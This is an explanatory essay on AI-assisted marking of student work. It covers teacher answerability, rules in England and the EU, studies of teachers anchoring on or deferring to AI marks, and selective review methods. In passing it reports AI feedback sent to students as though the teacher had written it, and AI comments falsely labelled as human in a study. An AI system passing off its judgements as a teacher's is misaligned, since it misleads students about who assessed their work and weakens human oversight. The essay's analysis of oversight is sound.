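Lower ratings don't necessarily mean less learning. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* describes an older experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, who told some students that detailed comments on their essays came from an instructor and others that a computer had written them. What students were told about the source had little effect on their performance.

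However, it may affect effort. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 adults an online coding tutorial with comments from Claude Sonnet 4. They told one group the comments came from a human teaching assistant, and two others that they came from AI. One AI group received its comments after five seconds. The other waited 60 seconds, as the "human" group did, so that speed would not distort the comparison.

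People who believed a person was reading their code spent about 16 minutes on each module, compared with 12 for people who waited just as long for comments labelled as AI. This difference didn't meet the stricter threshold Morris and Maes had set because they were testing several outcomes. The wait itself may have helped, because people who waited for AI comments wrote more complex programs than those who got them immediately.

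But 46% of the people in the "human" group didn't believe the label. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew their comments came from AI, and more of them admitted to skimming the comments. Morris and Maes suspect that the apparent deception put them off, but people who were already bored with the tutorial may have been less inclined to believe that someone was helping them. Nobody can assign belief at random, so the study can't separate these explanations. With the doubters included, the "human" label brought little or no advantage on average.

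The experiment is a warning to teachers who send AI-drafted comments under their own names, although students who know their teacher may be more trusting than strangers online. Morris and Maes suggest testing a label such as "AI-assisted feedback reviewed by your instructor", which might keep some of the benefit of human attention without deceiving anyone, as long as the instructor has really reviewed the comments.

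## The final decision: what it means for a teacher to make it

Most official guidance lets AI help with marking as long as a person makes the final decision. But a teacher who clicks "approve" under a machine's mark can make it official without having decided anything. A teacher makes the final decision on a piece of work if four conditions hold:

- The teacher has seen the work itself, not only the model's account of it.
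- The teacher can change the mark, which takes time and authority as well as a box to type in.
- The teacher has reasons for the mark that come from the work.
- The teacher answers for the result, by explaining it to the student and correcting it if it is wrong.

People can meet some of these conditions without the others. A head of department may have the power to change every mark in a year group, and may have to defend those marks to parents, without having read any of the scripts. A colleague who reads one essay may have good reasons to think it deserves a First but lack the power to award it.

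A teacher's reasons for a decision can come from a model's feedback. If the feedback includes a comment that an essay ignores the main counterargument, and the teacher checks the essay and finds that it does, the teacher now has that reason. A teacher who repeats the comment without checking doesn't, because the comment may be wrong.

### Three teachers with thirty essays

Suppose three teachers each have 30 essays of 1,500 words, and a model has drafted a mark for every essay. Anna approves all 30 draft marks in five minutes. Ben reads each essay and decides on a mark before looking at the model's. Carla reads the six essays that the software has flagged as doubtful and accepts the model's marks for the other 24.

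| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen the work | No | Yes | Six essays |
| Can change the mark | Yes, but has no basis for doing so | Yes | Yes, but has a basis for only six |
| Has reasons for the mark | No | Yes | For six essays |
| Answers for the result | In name | Yes | For six marks, and for relying on the system |

Anna spends ten seconds on each draft, long enough to read about 40 words at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Reading all 30 essays at that speed would take three hours. She has authorised the marks but hasn't decided them, and if a student asks why an essay got 58, she will have to read it for the first time to find out.

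Anna could spend ten seconds on each draft and still make all 30 decisions if the drafts were marks for one-line answers, such as the highest common factor of 84 and 126. That would be enough time to read each answer and check its mark.

A teacher can still decide every mark, even if seeing the model's mark sometimes changes their mind. Suppose a teacher, Ben, gives an essay 62, sees that the model gave it 70, then rereads it and finds a good point in the conclusion that he had missed. If he raises the mark to 66 for that point, the decision is still his. If he finds nothing new and moves to 66 just to split the difference, he can't tell the student what earned the extra four marks.

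Carla decides six marks. For the other 24, she trusts the system because it raised no flag. That may be sensible if the flags pick out the marks most likely to be wrong, but she hasn't decided what mark each of those 24 essays should get. If a school told parents that "a teacher decides every mark", that would be true of Ben but not of Carla.

### The argument from answerability

The usual case for requiring a person to decide runs:

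1. A grade is an official judgement with consequences for the student.
2. Whoever issues such a judgement must be able to give reasons for it and answer for it.
3. A model cannot do this.
4. Therefore, a person must decide the grade.

The first premise is plainly true of exam grades and degree marks. Ofqual (2026) calls high-stakes qualifications a social contract between students, educators and society. The premise is much less true of a practice essay, so the argument gives little reason to stop a student from asking a chatbot to mark a draft.

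Anyone who thinks students should be able to appeal will find it hard to deny the second premise. The British government's principles for regulating AI, which Williamson lists, include accountability and "contestability and redress".

One of the two claims in the third premise, that a model can't give reasons, is doubtful. A model can write a rationale for any mark. The rationale may not describe what produced the mark, but human markers don't always know what influenced them either. In the study by Morin and colleagues, some examiners guessed from the handwriting that a candidate was a boy. A student needs a reason that justifies the mark, and anyone can check that reason against the student's work, whether it came from a person or a model.

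It is harder to see how a model could answer for a mark. The engineering teacher Swanson (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* that software can propose a judgment but "cannot own one." A model can't lose its job or be held to a promise, and its provider may have withdrawn it by the time a student appeals.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They show that someone who can answer for the grade must issue it, but not that this person must also judge the work. The argument needs a further premise that nobody can properly answer for a grade without having judged the work. Much of the disagreement is about that premise.

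### Objections

Exam boards already separate marking from teaching. A pupil who takes a GCSE never meets the examiner, and the board issues the grade and handles any review. Because the grade combines marks from several papers, perhaps no single person decided it. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* similarly states that assessment has never relied on one human judgement, which is why double marking, moderation and statistical monitoring exist. So the pupil's own teacher need not decide the grade, but this doesn't show that the answers can go unread, because examiners still read the written answers that make up the total.

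A second objection is that an institution can take responsibility for a system's marks. Universities already do this with multiple-choice tests, which software marks without anyone reading them. The university can say exactly why a student lost a mark, because the right answer was B and the student chose C. If a language model marks an essay, the university may be able to say only that the system usually agrees with examiners, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain why this essay got 58 instead of 64.

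The university could fill the gap by having someone read and re-mark the essay on request. But this would help only students who ask, and a student with a wrong but believable mark may not. Students may be more willing to ask if they know AI was involved in the marking. Swanson has found that students will say "The AI got this wrong" long before they will say a teacher did, though this is one teacher's experience.

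The objection from accuracy is more serious. Suppose that, out of 1,000 candidates close to a grade boundary, examiners would give 150 the wrong grade and a model would give 100 the wrong grade. Insisting on the examiners' marks would then mean 50 more wrong grades, and a clear explanation isn't much comfort to a candidate who got the wrong grade.

The strength of this argument depends on the work being graded. On GCSE questions like those that Fox and colleagues used, the best models may already be as accurate as a single examiner. This hasn't been established for the psychology assignments in the study by Corsi and colleagues. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking in high-stakes exams under the right conditions, but finds that current evidence doesn't support a general case for it. New evidence could change that, but someone would still have to answer to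 the 100 candidates to whom the model gave the wrong grade.

The argument from answerability therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. A person or an institution must answer for every grade, and someone must read the work before giving a student reasons for the mark. Whether someone must read every piece before the marks go out depends on how accurate the system is, how much the grade matters and how easily a student can get a re-mark.

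### Refusing, reviewing and sampling

Some teachers won't use AI on student work at all. Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026) is by a teacher who uses AI to find vocabulary and make images for lessons, but has promised students never to evaluate their writing with it. The teacher argues that students work harder at writing when they know a person will read it. The teacher has also learned how young people think from reading 20 years of their essays and stories, and says that skill would decay if software did the reading. Williamson raises a similar concern about exams, where less human marking could mean less expertise in assessment.

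This argument doesn't depend on the model being inaccurate, so it would still apply to a better model. The teacher's claims about accuracy are weaker. One is that ChatGPT couldn't pass the Advanced Placement exams in English, but that result is years old, and taking an exam is a different task from marking one. Another is that when school districts appealed AI scores on a state English exam, human scorers gave significantly different ones. The districts presumably appealed scores that looked wrong, so the appeals can't show how often the AI was wrong overall.

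Refusing AI can also make feedback slower or less individual. The teacher has almost 200 students, and writing remarks on one round of essays can take weeks. To return work sooner, the teacher sometimes gives only rubric scores, reuses saved comments, or teaches a lesson on the problems that many essays share. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) calculates that reading a 1,500-word essay from each of 50 university students and writing 200 words in reply to each comes to 85,000 words, almost the length of George Orwell's *1984*. Copeland still advises caution, because students who get feedback that their instructor has barely looked at miss out on the expertise they came for.

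Swanson uses AI to grade but reviews every draft. After two days of school trips in 2024, Swanson came back to about 450 ungraded assignments. Normally, Swanson would have marked them credit or no credit, without comments. The backlog led Swanson to build a tool that graded designs, code and photographs of physical work against a rubric. The tool could also send the grade and comment to the student automatically.

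A student once came up to Swanson, happy about an encouraging comment that Swanson hadn't written or even seen. The comment had prompted the student to redo an assignment.

The comment was accurate and it had worked, but Swanson was troubled that the student had received it as a teacher's judgement when the teacher hadn't made one. Answerability doesn't fully explain what was wrong, since no important grade was at stake and Swanson could have answered for the comment afterwards. The student was encouraged because he believed, falsely, that his teacher had looked at his work and thought well of it. Students may accept software that checks their code, but encouragement from a teacher means something only if the teacher gives it.

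In April 2026, Swanson removed the automatic return. The tool now drafts every grade and comment, and Swanson edits, rejects or approves each one before a student sees it. Swanson thinks reviewing has to mean checking the work against the rubric rather than glancing at a score. Even at one minute each, 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours. The tool has sometimes taken off points for work it missed, usually because a screenshot was cut off or the writing was faint, and Swanson restored the points when students complained. Swanson doesn't say whether any of these errors got past the new review. If any did, reading every draft wasn't enough to catch them. It would take experiments to show how well teachers' checks work in general.

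Others would let models mark most of the work and have people check some of it. The e-Assessment Association describes a project in which AI marks agreed with a moderated benchmark more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of answers. The system sent answers to a person when its confidence was low and kept a record of every decision. The association argues that this lets examiners concentrate on the answers where their expertise is most useful. However, the association exists to promote technology in assessment, and it doesn't name the project or say what kind of answers were marked. If they were short factual answers, 91% is less impressive than it would be for essays. Agreement of 91% also leaves 900 disagreements in every 10,000 answers, and the referrals help with these only if the system had low confidence in its marks for them.

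When teachers check only a sample of marks, nobody has decided the marks that go unchecked, as with Carla. Supporters of sampling therefore shouldn't say that a teacher makes every final decision. They can fairly say that a tired teacher on the thirtieth essay isn't an ideal judge either, and that the institution has tested the system, monitors its results and re-marks work on request.

### The rules in England

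In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, which require human judgement in marking (Ofqual, 2024). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) quotes the definition of an assessor, which begins "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual's other reason was the risk of bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. Better models could reduce that risk, but even a perfectly accurate model would not be a person, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before a model could mark alone.

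That doesn't look imminent. In a January 2026 blog post, Ofqual called AI promising for training markers and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children, includes the statement that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

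A ban on AI as the "sole marker" doesn't make clear whether a person may check only a sample of scripts. If a person checks one script in ten, AI isn't the only marker of the exam, but it is the only marker of the other nine scripts. Williamson's paper is stricter and says that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. It leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires. People could second-mark every script or only some, or experts could monitor only the statistics.

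The rules are clear for coursework and other assessments that schools mark themselves. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large exam boards, says in *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) that schools may let teachers use AI to help, but a person must still go through every piece of work "in its entirety" and decide its mark, whatever the AI's result. The assessor remains responsible for the mark. If the 30 essays were coursework for a qualification, Ben would comply, but Anna and Carla would not. He would have to reach his own judgement, but the rule doesn't require him to read the essays before seeing the model's marks.

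The government is more relaxed about everyday marking. The Department for Education's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025) says that teachers may use AI to mark work and give feedback. They must check that the output is accurate and appropriate, and they and their school or college have final responsibility for it. The guidance doesn't say that they must read every piece in full. Anna probably couldn't check a mark for accuracy without looking at the essay, but a teacher could quickly check the marks for 30 quiz answers.

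### European law

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and users have extra duties. In education, the category covers "AI systems intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026), including when the results steer a student's learning.

A marking tool can be high-risk even when a teacher stays in charge. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes, among its examples of high-risk systems, tools that propose grades for tests and assignments that count towards a final evaluation. A learning assistant that gives students feedback during the year is also high-risk if teachers then use its reports to help decide final grades. A language app that people choose to use for themselves, with no certificate at the end, is not high-risk.

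The Act exempts some tools that do only a limited job. The Commission's examples include:

- a calculator that averages a student's existing grades;
- a checker that looks for ambiguous wording in an exam a teacher has written;
- a program that flags unusual patterns in an instructor's past grading for a person to investigate.

Another exception covers a system that performs only "a preparatory task to an assessment", according to Article 6 in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. Software that turns handwriting into typed text would probably qualify, since the Commission exempts text processing and translation in university admissions, but software that drafts a mark would not qualify, because the draft can influence the result. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exception must document why and register the system.

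Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article secures Anna's power to change a mark, but it doesn't require anyone to read each piece of work, so she could have all these powers and never use them.

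Schools and companies now have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for these duties, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date for education. Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could affect some state schools.

Data-protection law focuses on the decision rather than the tool. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A degree class could well be significant enough, but a homework mark probably isn't. European regulators' guidance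 requires human oversight to be meaningful and not "a token gesture", so Anna's approval might not count. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions, with safeguards, but it also treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

### Universities and American schools

*LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) sets out the London School of Economics' rules for a pilot year. It distinguishes AI-assisted marking, in which a person makes every decision, from AI-generated marking, which has little or no human involvement. The school bans AI-generated marking except for multiple-choice tests and similar formats that computers already marked. Staff should do the primary reading themselves "except in specific circumstances", which the document doesn't define.

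In one of its examples, a lecturer with more than 100 essays reads each one and notes which criteria it met and how well before using AI. The lecturer then gives these anonymous notes and the rubric to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and edits the comments it drafts. Copilot can still word a comment badly, but it can't misread the essay because it never receives it.

Swanson reports that, under New York City's guidance for public schools, AI must not replace educators' decision-making, and that US states are considering rules on human review and student data. The guidance doesn't define what counts as replacing a teacher's decision, so a school could claim that Anna, Ben and Carla all keep the decision.

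Rules on disclosure are often more specific. The British Council (2026) advises teachers to check AI marks by hand before sharing them and to disclose AI-assisted grading in official records. Swanson suggests telling students that AI drafts the comments and grades and that the teacher reviews them, which is more informative than "AI may be used".

Institutions differ on what happens when a student objects. Swanson and a school administrator agreed that a teacher should re-grade any contested work by hand. The London School of Economics applies the usual university rule that students can't challenge academic judgement, even when staff have used AI-assisted feedback, as long as they used it appropriately. That rule makes sense for Ben's marks, since an academic has read the essay and judged it. If Anna worked there, a student contesting one of her marks could fairly argue that the rule didn't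 apply because she had made no academic judgement.

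## Does a teacher's check catch the machine's errors?

Rules that let AI draft marks rely on the teacher to correct its errors. But seeing the draft mark may change how the teacher judges the work. For example, a teacher who would give an essay 70 when working alone might first see a mark of 58 on the screen. The teacher might then give the essay 66 if the 58 seems to come from a colleague, but 63 if it seems to come from an AI system.

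In this example, the student loses four marks to *anchoring*, the tendency to give a mark closer to a suggested one after seeing it. This can happen whether the suggestion comes from a person or a machine. The student loses another three marks to *deference to AI*, because the teacher corrects less of the error when they believe a machine made it. Researchers need a comparison group that sees no suggested mark to measure anchoring. They measure deference by showing everyone the same wrong mark and changing only whether it is labelled as coming from a person or from AI.

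### When the second marker can see the first mark

Examiners were anchoring on each other's marks long before AI could mark essays. In Murphy's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), two senior examiners re-marked 200 exam scripts, half of which still carried the first examiner's marks and comments. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) reports that the new marks differed from the originals by an average of 2.7 marks when the examiners could see the originals and 5.5 when they couldn't. Vidal Rodeiro (2007) found a similar pattern in GCSE English and classical Greek, with an average difference of 0.7 marks when the original marks were visible and about 2 when they weren't.

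A second mark can be closer to the first without being less accurate. Ofqual tested this with 32 senior examiners and 280 scripts from candidates who had asked for a check of their results. The researchers estimated each script's true score by averaging several examiners' blind marks. They found that 74% of the original marks were within two marks of that estimate, compared with 86% when two examiners marked blind and then agreed a mark. Reviewing the script with the original mark in view came second overall, ahead of a single blind re-mark, even though the true scores were averages of the single blind re-marks, which should have favoured that method.

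One likely reason is that a reviewer who sees an earlier mark can combine it with their own judgement. If the two markers' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of six marks, a reviewer who averages the two marks reduces the standard deviation to about 4.2.

Anchoring on the first mark is riskier when the first marker tends to err in one direction. Corsi and colleagues' models marked First-class psychology essays about 12 marks too low. A lecturer who moved halfway towards those marks would mark the same essays about six marks too low on average. Anchoring may improve accuracy when the first mark is a colleague's, but it passes on a model's bias.

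An AI-detection score can affect a teacher's mark even though it isn't a suggested mark. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to evaluate the same Chinese course paper. A report from a fictitious detector put its AI content at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the paper a lower percentage score and rated its originality, language and logical structure lower. They might reasonably doubt the originality of a paper that AI seemed to have written, but its logical structure didn't depend on who wrote it.

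The percentage seems to have made teachers suspicious and led them to read the paper less favourably. The researchers describe it as an anchor, but a simple pull towards 87 would have raised the scores.

### The same wrong mark with a different label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of telling teachers that a mark came from AI. The researchers randomly assigned 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to four groups. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or ancient Greek, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

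The suggested mark was always wrong. The exercise had five parts, and a list beside it showed which of the student's answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far that mark was from the fair one in either direction.

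| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap left, colleague's label | Average gap left, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With the harsh mark, the AI label made the remaining gap about 22% larger, after adjustment for differences between the teachers, their subjects and their counties. Without adjustment, the difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting is reasonable because random assignment can leave small imbalances between groups, but the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of a point to half a point.

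The AI label made no detectable difference with the lenient mark, but the interval is too wide to rule out an effect. It includes a 0.41-point increase in the gap, which is larger than the effect estimated for the harsh mark.

Teachers left much of the error in place under either label, which is a larger problem in the table than the effect of the AI label. When they believed a colleague had given the harsh mark of 5 instead of 8, 1.39 points of the three-point error remained, or 46%. With the AI label, 53% remained, seven percentage points more. The lenient error was corrected even less, with over 60% remaining under either label.

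Anchoring doesn't explain all of that remaining gap. Goulas and colleagues had no group that marked the exercise without a suggestion, and teachers given the same work don't all choose the same mark. Some may have thought that four correct answers out of five deserved a 7. Before the experiment, the teachers marked a different sample exercise with no suggested mark, and their marks had a standard deviation of more than two points, though some of that spread may come from using different exercises for different subjects.

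### Who deferred, and why

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), those who taught humanities (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou points out that the people introducing AI to schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. That would be a problem for a school that has its most enthusiastic AI user do the checking. But the intervals for some of these groups overlap, and the researchers advise caution in comparing them.

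After choosing a mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and understanding of the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. They interpret this to mean that teachers see strictness from a machine as a sign of competence, so they leave the low mark unchanged.

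This is much less certain than the effect. The researchers assigned the labels at random but couldn't do the same with teachers' opinions, and they call the evidence about opinions suggestive. Teachers rated the grader after giving their marks, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated the grader highly to justify that choice.

The paper's own figures are also hard to reconcile with the explanation, which requires the AI label to have raised perceived ability. The paper reports that teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. Both could be true if the statistical adjustments reversed the difference, but the paper doesn't explain this.

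### How far the result applies to real marking

Each teacher marked only one piece of work, so the experiment can't show whether teachers become more suspicious after catching several errors or more trusting after seeing many accurate marks. No student's grade was at stake. The median teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, suggests that people may agree with AI more readily when mistakes have no consequences.

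The most important detail is that teachers had a list of the correct answers, so they could find the fair mark by counting them and multiplying by two. The experiment therefore tested whether teachers would overrule a visible error much more than whether they could find one. An ordinary essay comes with no list of which points are right, so a mark of 58 doesn't stand out as wrong when the essay deserved 66.

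More errors might therefore survive in real marking. But an unclear mark scheme might push some teachers to rely more on their own judgement, and Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could each lead to more or fewer errors surviving. The sample was also Greek, and somewhat older and better educated than the country's teachers as a whole.

### "A teacher will check it, so errors do no harm"

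A teacher's check corrects a machine's error only if the teacher has enough time, looks at the work, notices the error and is willing to overrule the machine.

Some teachers may barely check the AI's output. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports on the year-long British pilot behind the earlier warning that human oversight may not save academics time. Jisc, which supports technology in colleges and universities, warns that a teacher might simply scan the work and the AI's feedback before clicking "next". This need not be laziness, since people adopt the tools to reduce their workload and so expect to be able to trust some of the output. Jisc doesn't say how often this happened.

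Noticing an error is harder still, because many errors are invisible in the model's output. When the agent that marked computer graphics papers gave credit for an option the student had crossed out, a teacher could find the mistake only by going back to the page. Expertise helps but doesn't fully protect against missed errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Radiology differs from marking, and we can't tell from the study whether the radiologists were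 anchored by the suggested ratings or deferred to the system, but they were trained people doing their own job.

People's willingness to disagree with the machine depends partly on how much work it takes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 American adults check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. When participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A marking screen with an "approve" button and a compulsory explanation for every change would create the same incentive to accept the machine's answer. FeedbackWriter's empty score boxes remove some of that incentive, since the teaching assistant has to enter a score either way.

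The Michigan assistants reversed about 11% of FeedbackWriter's judgements, while an expert differed from the underlying model on about 15%. Even if every reversal was right, the assistants probably missed some errors.

Time affects the other three. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide. Jisc asks what purpose AI serves if the teacher has to put significant effort into reviewing both the work and the feedback, which is a fair question about any marking tool sold as both quick and fully checked.

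A teacher's check can leave many errors uncorrected even when each step mostly works. Suppose a teacher has time for 90% of the pieces, looks properly at 90% of those, notices 90% of the errors in that work and is willing to correct 90% of the errors they notice. The check then corrects about 66% of the errors. Some corrections will be only partial, like moving a mark from 5 to 7 when the work deserved 8.

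Repeated exposure to AI marks may also make a teacher worse at checking them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe their earlier finding that people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors when they later worked without it. If the same happens in marking, a teacher who spends a term approving compressed marks may start to compress their own. Nobody has shown this for marking, but it would be hard to spot, because the teacher's unaided marks would appear to confirm the model's.

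A teacher's check is still worth keeping, because teachers in the Greek experiment removed about half of the harsh error even when they thought a machine had made it. But the check is a poor reason to accept a model that makes many errors.

### Judging first

The remedy with the best evidence is for people to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose the best teaching plan and the best reason for it, each from four options. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished tasks. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the assumption that the silence meant a lack of engagement.

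One group chose an answer, then saw the AI recommendation and gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation before choosing, and could also reconsider. Six of the 12 recommendations matched an expert panel's preferred answer, and six were wrong. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched the panel's.

| Recommendation | Correct, judged first | Correct, saw AI first |
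|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first also nearly halved the share of answers that copied the misleading advice completely, from 46.8% to 25.8%. Trainees who judged first still abandoned a correct initial answer in 10.3% of the misleading cases.

People who judge first may cling to their own mistakes when the AI is right. Yan found no significant loss from this, but the interval includes a moderate one. The overall benefit of judging first depends on how often the AI is wrong. On Yan's figures, if the AI is wrong half the time, people who judge first are right about 59% of the time, compared with 52% for those who see the AI's answer first. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, the figures are 64.0% and 63.3%. Judging first then hardly changes the average, but it still protects the students whose work the AI gets wrong.

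That study tested trainees choosing between teaching plans, not experienced teachers marking work, but its result fits one from law. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which people who judged a case before receiving wrong AI support stayed closer to the testimony than those who received the support first. Jisc also describes reading the work and making notes before seeing the AI's feedback as a successful approach for teachers, but gives no figures. This takes extra time, so a school still has to decide which work justifies it.

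### Warnings, pay, training and explanations

Warning people about an AI's errors helps a little. Vicente and Matute asked people to classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease, using an AI that made systematic errors. In one experiment with 175 students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. Stating the error rate reduced how often students followed bad suggestions more than stating the accuracy did, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much of the AI's bias people picked up. But in a third experiment, people with AI support made more errors than people working alone, even though a warning gave some protection. The task was easy without AI, since people only had to judge which of two colours was more common in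 the image, so the AI's help had little benefit to offset its mistakes.

Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit from paying people for accuracy. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. The researchers measured these attitudes a week before the task but didn't try to change them, so the result doesn't show that making teachers more sceptical would improve their checking. Still, a department could reasonably avoid choosing only AI enthusiasts as checkers.

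Evidence on training is limited. Megalokonomou says telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. As of August 2026, the team was still developing a training programme for teachers. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a web article about the Greek experiment, lists a preprint by Puppart and Aru titled "Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance". A short lesson may well be too little, but no trial yet shows that a longer one helps teachers catch wrong marks.

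It is unclear whether showing teachers the model's reasons would help them catch its errors, because research in other fields has produced mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations made people rely on AI more, and a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A teacher who would have questioned a wrong mark shown without explanation may accept it when the model gives a fluent reason.

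Two registered trials could answer some of these questions for marking, though neither registry entry lists any results:

- Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to give about 1,500 teachers no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a short rationale and details of the task or rubric. Some of the AI marks would be wrong. The group without a suggestion would help to measure the pull of an AI mark, which the Greek experiment couldn't do. The trial was due to finish in January 2026.
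- Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned for 3,000 teachers to mark a real handwritten script under different student names. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The trial was due to finish in July 2026. It would test teachers' own bias on identical work, as well as whether AI help reduces it.

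Until such results appear, a school can measure how often its own teachers catch errors. A head of department could place some deliberately wrong draft marks among the real ones, much as exam boards seed an examiner's pile, then remove them before any student sees a result. Twenty would be enough for a rough estimate. If teachers caught 12 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

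## Selective review: choosing which work the teacher must re-mark

A teacher with 100 scripts and time to re-mark only 25 has to choose which 25. A random choice shows roughly how often the model is wrong, but most of its errors will be among the other 75. In *selective review*, software picks the scripts whose marks seem most likely to be wrong, and the model's marks for the rest stand. The benefit depends on how well the software identifies doubtful marks.

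A common sign of doubt is disagreement between repeated runs. In this invented example, a model marks each of the 100 scripts several times, and its final mark is wrong on 20 of them. On 12 of those 20 the runs disagree, and on 8 they agree. The runs also disagree on 20 of the 80 scripts that end up with the right mark. If the teacher corrects every error in the scripts they re-mark, the choices compare as follows:

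| Scripts the teacher re-marks | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 25 at random | 5 on average | 15 on average |
| The 25 with the most varied marks | At most 12 | At least 8 |

Selective review can correct more than twice as many errors as re-marking scripts chosen at random. But even if the teacher re-marked all 32 scripts on which the runs disagreed, 8 errors would still reach students. The runs agreed on those 8 wrong marks just as consistently as they did on 60 correct ones, so the teacher can't use agreement to tell them apart.

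### Marking the same answer 20 times

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested a procedure of this kind called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation):

1. A model marks the same answer 20 times.
2. The software takes the most frequent score as the provisional one.
3. It measures certainty as the share of runs that gave that score. If 14 of the 20 runs agree, certainty is 0.7.
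4. It sends answers with a certainty below 0.7 to a teacher, whose score replaces the model's.
5. It keeps the provisional score for every other answer.

The data were answers from 46 graduate students in an introductory programming course for psychologists to 130 questions over five assignments. Some answers were in code and some in words. Three or four of the researchers scored each answer by hand from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, and the most frequent human score counted as correct.

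The researchers used the first assignment to choose the threshold. For each version of the system, they looked for the threshold with the highest F1 score, which here is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{errors flagged}}{2 \times \text{errors flagged} + \text{correct marks flagged} + \text{errors missed}}$$

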